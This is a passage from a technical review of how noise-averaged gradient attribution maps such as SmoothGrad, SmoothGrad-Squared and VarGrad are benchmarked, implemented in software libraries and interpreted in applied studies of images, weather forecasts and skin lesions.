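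Cai and colleagues object to how ROAD fills in deleted pixels. Many attribution methods compare the input with a reference image that stands for missing features, such as a black picture. If the explanation treats black as "missing" but the test fills the gaps with something else, the test may be biased. This objection applies to Integrated Gradients, the method for which ROAD reversed the order, but not to SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad computed from plain gradients, because these use no reference image.

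Their own solution is to keep the top-ranked pixels, fill the rest with the reference value and retrain only briefly. They defend it partly on the grounds that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expect from theory. This is a weak argument, because a benchmark is supposed to test such expectations. The expectation also failed on one of their two ImageNet networks, a transformer called SwinT, where Integrated Gradients did about as well as random selection.

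Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAR and ROAD miss differences between maps because they delete pixels completely, one at a time. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. A map with values (1, 2) matches the difference between the classes better than a map with values (2, 1). But accuracy falls only when both pixels are gone, so the two maps get the same score.

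Their alternative subtracts a small multiple of each image's map from the image, then uses an image-generating model to make the result look natural again. They include SmoothGrad but neither unsigned variant. The method would suit those variants badly, because subtracting a map without negative values can only darken pixels, even where brightening them would lower the score.

Both tests remain in use despite these criticisms. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests a new version of Integrated Gradients with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and with ROAD on ImageNet, and the new version ranks first in both. The paper also compares attributions with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, a test that deletes no pixels and so cannot suffer from mask leakage. Its comparisons do not include SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

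## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

In some tests of attribution maps, researchers know part of the right answer beforehand. They may place the relevant pixels in the image, or replace a network's weights with random numbers, which should change the map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad find planted objects somewhat better than the plain gradient does, but much worse than the best methods. The results of the random-weight tests depend heavily on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the maps, and these two methods produce no negative values.

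### Questions about rendered objects

For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question about it, such as what the small sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, the answer depends on one object, and the rendering program records which pixels that object covers. On average, it covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, or 2.6 per cent. The network answered 98.2 per cent of these questions correctly, and the main comparison uses only those it answered correctly.

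Each map gets two scores between 0 and 1. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the map's values on the object divided by the sum over the whole image. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. A map unrelated to the image would get about 0.03 on both.

| Map | Mass on the object | Top pixels on the object | Top pixels on any object |
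|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad, best version | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation is the most accurate method. It passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions. VarGrad is clearly better than the plain gradient at finding the target object. The test uses a raw class score from a ReLU network, for which the Hessian-row formula predicts a blank VarGrad map. Yet more than half of the map's mass falls on an object that covers 2.6 per cent of the picture.

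The last column uses a larger mask that covers every object in the scene, about 16 per cent of the image. Here VarGrad does worse than the plain gradient. Its highest values are often on the right object, but most of the next-highest are on the background, which carries no information about the answer.

The "SmoothGrad" row combines scores from two different maps, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the best one for each score. For mass, the best version squares the gradients before averaging, so the 0.60 is SmoothGrad-Squared's score. For the top pixels, the best version was SmoothGrad without squaring, using the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colours. This is the ranking by $|m_i|$ that Hooker and colleagues left out of ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared was also tried for this score, so it scored at most 0.49. With the 300 noisy copies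 used here, the sampling error of $m_i$ is about 4.5 times smaller than with ROAR's 15 copies, which may be why $|m_i|$ did well.

The settings matter about as much as the choice of method. Both noise-based methods did best with 300 copies and a noise level of 5 per cent of the input range. With at most 100 copies and at least 10 per cent noise, which is closer to the usual advice, both would have scored at least 0.10 lower on mass and at least 0.08 lower on the top pixels. VarGrad would have scored at most 0.48 on mass, about the same as the plain gradient, and at most 0.38 on the top pixels, only slightly better than the plain gradient. Users can't tune the settings this way on an ordinary photograph, because they don't know the right answer.

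The planted object is the right answer only if the network uses it. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself, and the results were similar. However, the masks leave out shadows, which the network might use to recognise a shape.

### How the scores treat signs and scale

Both scores require one non-negative number per pixel, so signed maps lose their signs before scoring. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour values and kept the best for each method. Four of these ways set negative values to zero first. Integrated Gradients got its best mass score this way, so its signs were of some use. Unsigned maps have no negative values to discard. The other common choices use absolute values or squares, so reversing every sign in a map doesn't change the result. The benchmark therefore tests where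 a map's large values are, but not the direction of influence.

The mass score also depends on the map's scale. Suppose the object is one pixel with the value 3, and nine background pixels have the value 1. The mass score is $3/12 = 0.25$. Squaring every value raises it to $9/18 = 0.5$, and squaring again raises it to $81/90 = 0.9$, although the ranking of the pixels never changes. Most methods, including SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, got their best mass scores when the colours were combined by adding their squares. This step squared the SmoothGrad-Squared map a second time before scoring. The top-pixel score doesn't have this problem, so it compares maps of slopes with maps of squared slopes more fairly.

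In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a test where scale probably decided the outcome. They pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. The network classified bare backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so the known answer was that it relied on the background. They compared each attribution map with two masks using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures are in brightness, contrast and pattern. One mask was uniformly white on the background, and the other weighted the background by the attribution method's map of the scene without the animal.

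VarGrad scored 0.075 with the first mask, where most methods scored about 0.6, and 0.98 with the second, the highest of all 15 methods. A squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063 and 0.89. After squaring, a few pixels are bright and the rest are close to black, which looks nothing like a solid white background but a lot like another mostly black map. Neither pair of scores is good evidence about whether the maps found the right pixels. (The squared version is also not SmoothGrad-Squared as defined here, because the paper squares the finished average, which gives $m_i^2$.)

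### Averaging squared gradients over the training set

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, averages squared gradients over the $N$ images of the training set instead of over noisy copies of one input:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(s)})\right)^2,$$

where $f$ is the score of the class the network predicts for image $x^{(s)}$. This is the diagonal of the averaged table of slope products described earlier, and it gives the same map for every image.

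The main experiments use 8-by-8-pixel grey images that contain a four-pixel T or L, and networks with 234 parameters. In the linear task, the shape brightens its pixels. In the multiplicative task, it multiplies the random background values. In the third task, the shape moves and rotates. In the fourth, the class is the exclusive-or of two shape values, so it depends on whether they agree. Katakam measures the overlap between the brightest part of a map and the true shape by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

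| Task | Random map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Training-set average $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Multiplicative | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 | 0.337 |
| Moving shapes | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.080 |
| Exclusive-or | −0.008 | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.142 | −0.062 |

In the multiplicative task, the slope at a shape pixel is proportional to the random background value there, so it can be large in one image and close to zero in the next. The squared slopes don't cancel, so their average over many images is high at every shape pixel. When the shape moves between images, the same averaging spreads the map over all possible positions, and $G$ does barely better than a random map.

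Katakam attributes the failures on the exclusive-or task to gradients that cancel on average, but this can't be the whole explanation. Squared gradients don't cancel, as in the earlier example of the score $x_1x_2$, and the plain gradient isn't averaged. The scoring is also odd, since an ordinary overlap cannot be negative. $G$ did best on this task by another measure, how often the brightest pixel lies in the shape. It scored 0.497, against 0.326 for SmoothGrad and 0.048 for a random map. But $G$ has the same brightest pixel for every image, so its score only means that this pixel was in the marked shape about half the time.

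Katakam didn't test SmoothGrad-Squared, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. They do support its basic rationale, that squaring before averaging keeps influence that changes direction. But $G$ differs from SmoothGrad in both the squaring and the choice of images to average over, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. The choice of images probably matters a lot. Suppose the slope at a shape pixel equals its background value, and these values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across images. The average of the squares over the training set is then 1 for every shape pixel. If the value in one image is 0.1, SmoothGrad-Squared with $\sigma = 0.15$ gives only $0.1^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.0325$. It would miss that pixel in that image, arguably rightly, since the network barely responds to it there. For moving shapes, SmoothGrad-Squared should do better than $G$, because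 it stays close to one image and doesn't blur different positions together.

A larger test gives less support for averaging over the training set. Katakam trained a ResNet-18 to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominate a CLEVR-XAI scene, and scored the maps against a mask of all the objects. SmoothGrad had the best overlap, 0.179, compared with 0.149 for $G$, 0.130 for a random map and 0.109 for Integrated Gradients. Although SmoothGrad did better than $G$, the paper presents the result as confirmation of its main findings because $G$ beat Integrated Gradients. All the maps in these experiments are non-negative, so the experiments don't test direction either.

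### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a map that explains what the network learned should change if we replace them with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2018. They started at the output and randomised one layer after another until no trained weights remained. After each step, they computed the map again and compared it with the original.

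The workshop paper that introduced VarGrad also contains the first version of this test. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by Spearman rank correlation and concluded that networks with random weights give maps similar to those of trained networks. They suggested that the maps mostly reflect low-level structure in the image, which a network's architecture picks up even without training.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in the workshop paper *A Note About* that much of this similarity came from how the maps were compared. They examined only Integrated Gradients, on MNIST digits. This method multiplies an accumulated gradient by the difference between each pixel and the corresponding pixel in a reference image, here a black one. Every black pixel therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the weights are, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black.

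The workshop paper took absolute values before ranking, which puts all these shared zeros at the bottom of both maps. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

For $z = 0.5$ this is 0.86, and for $z = 0.8$ it is 0.98, so two maps that share only their zeros look almost identical. If we keep the signs, the zeros lie in the middle of the ranking instead. The other pixels fall above or below them independently in the two maps, so the correlation is zero.

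Sundararajan and Taly found this pattern on 50 images. With absolute values, the correlation stayed close to 1 as they randomised the network. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. This remainder came from multiplying by the image, since multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random maps and taking absolute values also gave 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. They said this shows only that the test hadn't shown such explanations to be untrustworthy, not that they are trustworthy.

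*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer paper that replaced the workshop paper, responds by reporting the rank correlation with and without absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues confirm that for Integrated Gradients the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as they randomise the top layers, while the unsigned one stays high. But they draw a different lesson from this, which is that visual inspection cannot tell a trained network from a partly random one, because a person can still make out a bird in the picture after much of the network has been randomised. Both sides have a point, since the signed values do depend on the weights, but many users look only at an unsigned picture.

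The same paper found that plain gradients changed as they should, but Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. For VarGrad, it shows only example maps in an appendix, from a small network trained on MNIST. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test with a larger network, VGG-16, and listed SmoothGrad and VarGrad among the methods that did better than others, which is favourable to VarGrad but rather vague.

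### Similarity measures and the meaning of a pass

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, with and without the multiplication by the image. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero in both cases once they randomised the last layer. SSIM, which responds to visible structure, stayed about twice as high with the multiplication as without. They recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of a map is simply the image.

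In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using this test to rank methods. SSIM contains the covariance between two maps, so a map of pure noise, which covaries with nothing, gets close to the best possible result. Grainy gradient maps benefit for the same reason. The test's results also conflict with other evidence. Guided Backpropagation does badly in the test, but it beat the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions of an image and recorded how far the prediction fell, and it was among the better methods on CLEVR-XAI.

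Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the upper layers changes the network less than it seems to. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because shortcut connections carry the signal past that layer. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar. They conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map, but not which of two maps that pass is better.

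Recent papers still differ in how they handle signs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses signed rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity, and treats the test only as a complement to others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean taking the absolute values of the maps before comparing them or the absolute value of the correlation itself.

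### Maps that have no sign to keep

Sundararajan and Taly's remedy was to keep the signs, which is impossible for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In an extreme case, multiplying all the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by −1 changes every raw class score $f$ to $-f$. The network then predicts the class that previously had the lowest score, and its accuracy collapses. Each method produces the same unsigned map for $f$ and $-f$, so no similarity measure could detect this change from the maps.

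Random weights scramble the signs of the slopes more thoroughly than their sizes. Binder and colleagues prove a related result about the forward pass: under random weights, a group of strongly active units usually still contributes more to the next layer than a weakly active group. If one group is ten times as active as another of the same size, the probability that the weaker group matches its contribution is about 3 per cent. The sizes of the slopes can also depend on the image. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a network with a single convolutional layer, the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are on, so edges stand out from uniform areas even when the filter is random.

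Averaging over noise may strengthen such a shared pattern in the unsigned maps. Suppose the slopes in both a trained and a random network have a standard deviation of 1 at half the pixels and 2 at the other half, but are otherwise independent and average to zero. The SmoothGrad maps of the two networks are then uncorrelated. The Pearson correlation between their squared slopes is 0.12 for a single noisy copy and 0.87 for SmoothGrad-Squared with 50 copies, because averaging reduces the random variation that obscures the shared pattern of sizes. VarGrad gives almost the same correlation. In practice, slopes at neighbouring copies are not independent, so the effect should be weaker.

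The 2020 study contains data that fit this account, although it compares networks trained on different tasks rather than random ones. Adebayo and colleagues explained 190 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST with a network trained on such images and with three networks trained on something else. The rank correlations between the maps were:

| Other network | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad ($m_i^2$) | VarGrad |
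|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained on digits | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same architecture, trained on birds and dogs | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.028 |

The first two columns are the same maps before and after squaring, so removing the sign is enough to raise the correlation from about 0 to about 0.4. The increase appeared only between networks with the same architecture, which suggests that the shared pattern comes from the architecture and the image together, not from what the networks learned. The plain gradient fits this explanation less well, because its correlation was also about 0 even though the paper defines that map with absolute values. Either the comparison kept the signs, or a single gradient is too noisy for the shared pattern to show.

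A high correlation after randomisation is therefore weak evidence against SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, since the slopes of both networks may be large in the same places. A low correlation is weak evidence for them, because sampling noise lowers it too. The test would be more informative with two more comparisons. Comparing two maps of the same trained network, made from separate sets of noisy copies, would show how high the correlation can get. Comparing maps of two independently randomised networks would show how much of it comes from the image and architecture alone. If the trained and random networks' maps correlate about as much as those of two random networks, and far less than the two maps of the trained network, the unsigned map depends on what the network learned.

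## How software and applied studies compute and read the maps

Software libraries and papers use the names SmoothGrad and VarGrad for different calculations. For the four derivatives 3, −1, 2 and 0 from the first section, "SmoothGrad" can be 1, 1.5, 3.5 or 0.94, depending on the library and its settings. Applied studies also interpret the numbers differently. Huang and Liu treat high variance as a sign of importance, while a study of weather forecasts describes it as sensitivity to noise.

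### What the libraries compute

In PAIR's library, every attribution method has a smoothing function, so users can smooth Integrated Gradients as easily as plain gradients. The README lists the default "magnitude" option without explaining that it squares each map before averaging. One README example, described as Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, leaves the option on, so it computes the mean of the squared maps. Another, described as Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad, calls the unsmoothed function, apparently by mistake, and adds no noise. The histox package, which is for analysing microscope slides of tissue, also calls PAIR's smoothing function, so it squares the maps unless the call turns the option off.

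MONAI, a library for medical imaging, has a class named SmoothGrad with PAIR's option names and default values. However, it takes a square root before dividing by the number of copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

Within one MONAI map, the features rank exactly as they do in SmoothGrad-Squared. But the values shrink as the number of noisy copies grows, so a map from 100 copies is about half as bright as one from 25. The values in two MONAI maps can be compared only if both maps use the same number of copies.

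Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, offers all three methods through a wrapper called NoiseTunnel, which works with any attribution method in the library. It computes VarGrad as the mean square minus the squared mean, which is the variance with a divisor of $n$. By default it uses five noisy copies and returns SmoothGrad. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from five copies has a sampling error of about 70 per cent of its average value, against about 20 per cent for 50 copies.

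Captum's default noise level is 1.0 in the units of the input, so its relative size depends on how the input is scaled. Many image models take standardised inputs, in which each colour channel spans about 4.4 units, so the default is about 23 per cent of the range, close to the usual advice. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the default equals the whole range and overwhelms the image, while for values between 0 and 255 it is negligible.

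A less visible problem arises when users wrap Captum's plain gradient method, which returns absolute values by default. NoiseTunnel then averages absolute slopes. SmoothGrad-Squared is unaffected, because squaring removes the sign, but SmoothGrad and VarGrad change. For the four derivatives above, the absolute values are 3, 1, 2 and 0. Their mean is 1.5 instead of 1, and their variance is $3.5 - 1.5^2 = 1.25$ instead of 2.5. If a feature's slope alternates between 1 and −1, its VarGrad value should be 1, but the variance of the absolute slopes is 0. The default therefore hides the features whose direction is least stable. Setting the gradient method's "abs" option to false fixes this.

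Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, has a separate class for each method. *Square Grad* averages the squared gradients, and *VarGrad* divides the sum of the squared distances from the mean by $n - 1$. Both take a model rather than another attribution method, so users can't wrap Integrated Gradients in them. The default noise level is 0.2 in input units. Xplique's developers recommend about 20 per cent of the input range, which matches the default only if the inputs run from 0 to 1.

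| | PAIR | Captum | Xplique | MONAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default result | $q$ | $m$ | $q$ or $v$, by class | $\sqrt{q/n}$ |
| Divisor of the variance | No VarGrad option | $n$ | $n-1$ | No VarGrad option |
| Default noise level | 0.15 × input range | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 × input range |
| Default number of copies | 25 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Other methods it can smooth | All in the library | All in the library | None | Guided Backpropagation |

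### Conflicting definitions

The table below applies the various definitions to the same four derivatives.

| Name | Source or setting | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Smilkov and colleagues; Captum with signed gradients | Mean | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Sarpong and Commey; Captum with its default gradient | Mean absolute value | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | PAIR, default | Mean square | 3.5 |
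| SmoothGrad | MONAI, default | Root of the sum of squares, divided by $n$ | 0.94 |
| VarGrad | Captum with signed gradients | Variance, divisor $n$ | 2.5 |
| VarGrad | Captum with its default gradient | Variance of absolute values | 1.25 |
| VarGrad | Xplique; Huang and Liu | Variance, divisor $n-1$ | 3.33 |

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad as the mean absolute gradient. They also describe it as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, although they note that only the signed average has that property.

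The score $x_1x_2$ shows why their formula and this description can't both hold in general. The mean absolute slope for $x_1$ is the average of $|x_2 + \epsilon_2|$, which changes with $x_2$ at the rate $2\Phi(x_2/\sigma) - 1$. Likewise, the mean absolute slope for $x_2$ changes with $x_1$ at the rate $2\Phi(x_1/\sigma) - 1$. If the two mean absolute slopes were the gradient of some function, both rates would equal its mixed second derivative. But at $x = (2, -1)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the rates are −0.95 and 1.00, so the mean absolute gradient is not the gradient of any function, smoothed or not. The two definitions do agree when every slope is positive or zero at every noisy copy.

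Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ only rescales a single variance map, but it matters when we combine maps. If a feature's slopes average zero over 50 copies, Xplique's VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared maps give $v/q = 50/49$, or 1.02, although the bound on reversals cannot exceed 1. Multiplying Xplique's variance by 49/50 restores the identity $q = m^2 + v$, provided all the maps use the same noisy copies, but separate calls to the library draw separate noise.

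The wording of Xplique's VarGrad page adds to the confusion. It attributes the method's cleaner pictures to the smoothing effect of an average and describes the output as "smoothed gradients". Taken literally, that description would lead a reader to wrongly expect both positive and negative values in the map.

### Adding up the colour channels

All four libraries return a separate SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad value for each colour channel, and someone has to turn three numbers into one per pixel. The order of operations can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the red, green and blue derivatives at one noisy copy are as follows:

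| Pixel | Derivatives | Add, then square | Square, then add | Largest square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| B | (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The sum of the three derivatives is the effect on the score of raising all the channels together, which brightens the pixel without tinting it. Adding the derivatives before squaring therefore measures sensitivity to brightness and ranks pixel B higher. Squaring them first also counts sensitivity to colour and ranks pixel A higher, because shifting that pixel from green towards red raises the score steeply.

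VarGrad's result also depends on whether the software sums the channels before or after taking the variance. If the derivatives are (1, −1, 0) at one noisy copy and (−1, 1, 0) at another, the channels have variances 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. But the sum of the channels is 0 at both copies, so its variance is 0. With (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), the variances still add up to 2, but the variance of the sum is 4.

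PAIR's greyscale display adds the absolute values of the channels after smoothing, so with the default option, PAIR squares the gradients before adding the channels. PAIR recommends a second, two-sided display when the sign matters, but with "magnitude" on, that display has no negative values. Xplique's plain gradient method, documented on its *Saliency Maps* page, takes the largest absolute value among the channels. Xplique's plain gradient and VarGrad maps may therefore differ partly because of how each combines the colours.

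Both PAIR displays clip the map at a chosen percentile and rescale it, so the brightest pixel has the value 1 even if the model hardly responds to any pixel. This removes the information that makes SmoothGrad-Squared useful for screening, because the upper bound on a feature's effect requires $q_i$ in its original units.

### VarGrad on weather forecasts

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* compares VarGrad with other maps on a network that forecasts the weather over France. The network receives 21 variables, such as temperature and wind at several heights, on a grid of 512 by 640 points about 2.5 kilometres apart. It predicts the next hour, and its output can be fed back in to forecast further ahead. The researchers mapped how the predicted average rainfall in a box around Paris depends on the west–east wind at the 250 hPa pressure level, roughly 10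 kilometres up. They did this for 100 heavy-rain events in 2023, using 20 noisy copies of each input and a noise level of 20 per cent of the input range.

They added noise only to the wind variable. VarGrad then leaves out how the slope for wind depends on temperature, humidity and the other variables, under the formula with separate noise levels. So a low value would not show that wind has a steady effect in different weather.

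The paper starts from the claim that noise moves the bright areas of a gradient map as well as changing their brightness. At noise levels below 40 per cent of the range, the forecast error grew by less than 1 per cent, but the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. The brightest point moved by up to about 32 kilometres for one-hour forecasts and 115 kilometres for five-hour ones. The paper attributes this movement partly to max-pooling, but the network it tests shrinks its internal grids with strided convolutions, so pooling is an unlikely cause. It also treats the map of the noise-free input as the true location, even though it calls such maps noisy elsewhere.

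Because of the displacement, VarGrad computed point by point can make a region look unstable even when its overall influence is constant. Suppose that in half the noisy copies the slope is 2 at one grid point and 0 at its neighbour, and in the other half the values are swapped. Each point has a SmoothGrad value of 1 and a VarGrad value of 1, which looks like an unstable effect. Yet the two slopes always add up to 2, so raising the wind equally at both points always has the same effect.

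WassersteinGrad, the paper's own method, combines the noisy maps into a consensus shape instead of averaging them point by point. It turns each map into a distribution of absolute gradient values and finds the distribution closest to all of them, measuring distance by how far mass would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The result has no signs. A second version restores them by multiplying the result by the gradient at the original input, but these signs may be unreliable because they come from a single gradient, without averaging over noise.

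The comparison measures sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few points account for most of the map's total. It measures faithfulness with a form of ROAD that checks whether masking the highest-ranked 1 to 15 per cent of grid points worsens the Paris forecast more than masking random points.

| Map | Sparsity, 1 hour | Faithfulness, 1 hour | Sparsity, 5 hours | Faithfulness, 5 hours |
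|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.810 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.539 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.757 |
| VarGrad | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.710 | 0.740 |

VarGrad was by far the sparsest of these, but part of this advantage comes from its squared units. Squaring the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises their Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42 without changing their ranking. Faithfulness depends only on the ranking, and the three methods' faithfulness scores are practically tied, given standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. WassersteinGrad scored highest at both lead times, but at five hours its score of 0.762 was only 0.005 above SmoothGrad's.

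The paper describes VarGrad as highlighting regions where the gradient is highly sensitive to local noise, and the mathematics supports this reading. The faithfulness test, however, uses VarGrad to rank points by importance. VarGrad's score suggests that, in this model, the gradient with respect to wind tends to vary most where wind matters most, at least for the top 15 per cent of points. This result covers only one network and one pair of variables, and it doesn't show whether stronger wind at those points would bring more or less rain to Paris.

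### Variance as a filter for photographs and skin lesions

Huang and Liu tested Guided AbsoluteGrad, which weights the mean absolute gradient by the variance, on 3,976 ImageNet photographs, 3,000 images of skin lesions and 5,432 photographs of places. They used a separate network for each dataset and kept only images that the network classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. All methods used 20 modified copies of each image.

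They designed their main measure themselves. It pastes the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of pixels onto a blank image and records the class probability each time. It then multiplies each probability by those pixels' share of the map's total value, and averages the five products. They also report the insertion score, an established measure that adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability. Higher is better for both.

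| Map | Own measure: ImageNet | Own measure: skin | Own measure: places | Insertion: ImageNet | Insertion: skin | Insertion: places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided AbsoluteGrad | 0.438 | 0.571 | 0.156 | 0.682 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| VarGrad | 0.381 | 0.508 | 0.123 | 0.681 | 0.753 | 0.495 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | 0.364 | 0.048 | 0.605 | 0.744 | 0.474 |

On the paper's own measure, the new method clearly beats VarGrad, which beats SmoothGrad. On insertion, the new method hardly differs from VarGrad. The results probably differ because the paper's measure rewards contrast. Squaring any non-negative map raises its score on that measure without changing the order of the pixels. In the reverse test, which deletes the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad beat both the new method and VarGrad on the two sets of photographs but lost to both on skin lesions.

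Their tests of the filter's threshold support the same conclusion. Raising the threshold from no filter to the 85th percentile improved their measure by 42 to 51 per cent but barely changed the insertion and deletion scores. The filter therefore mostly dimmed low-ranked pixels and left the order of the top-ranked ones unchanged. Measured against hand-drawn outlines of the ImageNet objects, the filtered maps did better than the unfiltered maps on one error measure and worse on another.

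The filter also depends on the units of the score, because it multiplies features below the threshold by their variance. For example, two features might both have a mean absolute gradient of 2, one with a variance of 5, above the threshold, and the other with a variance of 4, below it. The first keeps its value of 2, while the second rises to 8. The filter works as intended only if the variances below the threshold are less than 1, and rescaling the pixels or the score can raise them above 1.

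Huang and Liu read the skin-lesion maps as showing which areas matter, but they had no expert outlines to compare them with. Taking absolute values alone did not help on this dataset. Across five methods, it changed their measure by a factor of 0.98, compared with 2.00 on ImageNet. Even a perfect result on this measure would not show whether a darker patch raises or lowers the model's score for melanoma, which a dermatologist would probably want to know.

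The skin-lesion results show why method labels need checking. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient have identical scores on every measure, probably because both rows report the same map. Guided Backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLU units, and the EfficientNet family used here normally has a smoother unit instead.

### What a report of a map must state

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should publish the assumptions behind an attribution together with the picture, and propose a general checklist. For noise-averaged gradient maps, the differences above suggest these items:

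1. **The score.** Name the class and say whether the score is a raw output or a probability. For logistic regression, this decides whether VarGrad is blank. Xplique explains the network's last layer by default, although its developers recommend the one before softmax.
2. **The map at each noisy copy.** Say whether it is a signed gradient, an absolute gradient or another method, and give the reference image if there is one.
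3. **The formula.** Write out the mean, mean square or variance, with its divisor and any square root. A name such as "SmoothGrad" is not enough, and neither is "default settings" without the library and its version.
4. **The noise.** Give $\sigma$, the range of the inputs after preprocessing, the inputs that received noise and the number of copies. Since $\sigma$ can change VarGrad's ranking, show at least one other level.
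5. **The picture.** Give the order in which channels were squared and added, any clipping, and a colour scale in original units.
6. **The reading.** Say whether bright areas are supposed to show importance or instability. A claim about direction needs the signed SmoothGrad map from the same copies.

A caption can include most of this information, as in this example: "The map shows the root mean squared gradient of the raw melanoma score over 50 noisy copies of the image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 was added to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The squares were summed over the three colour channels before the root was taken, and no clipping was applied. Bright pixels are those to which the score is sensitive, in either direction."
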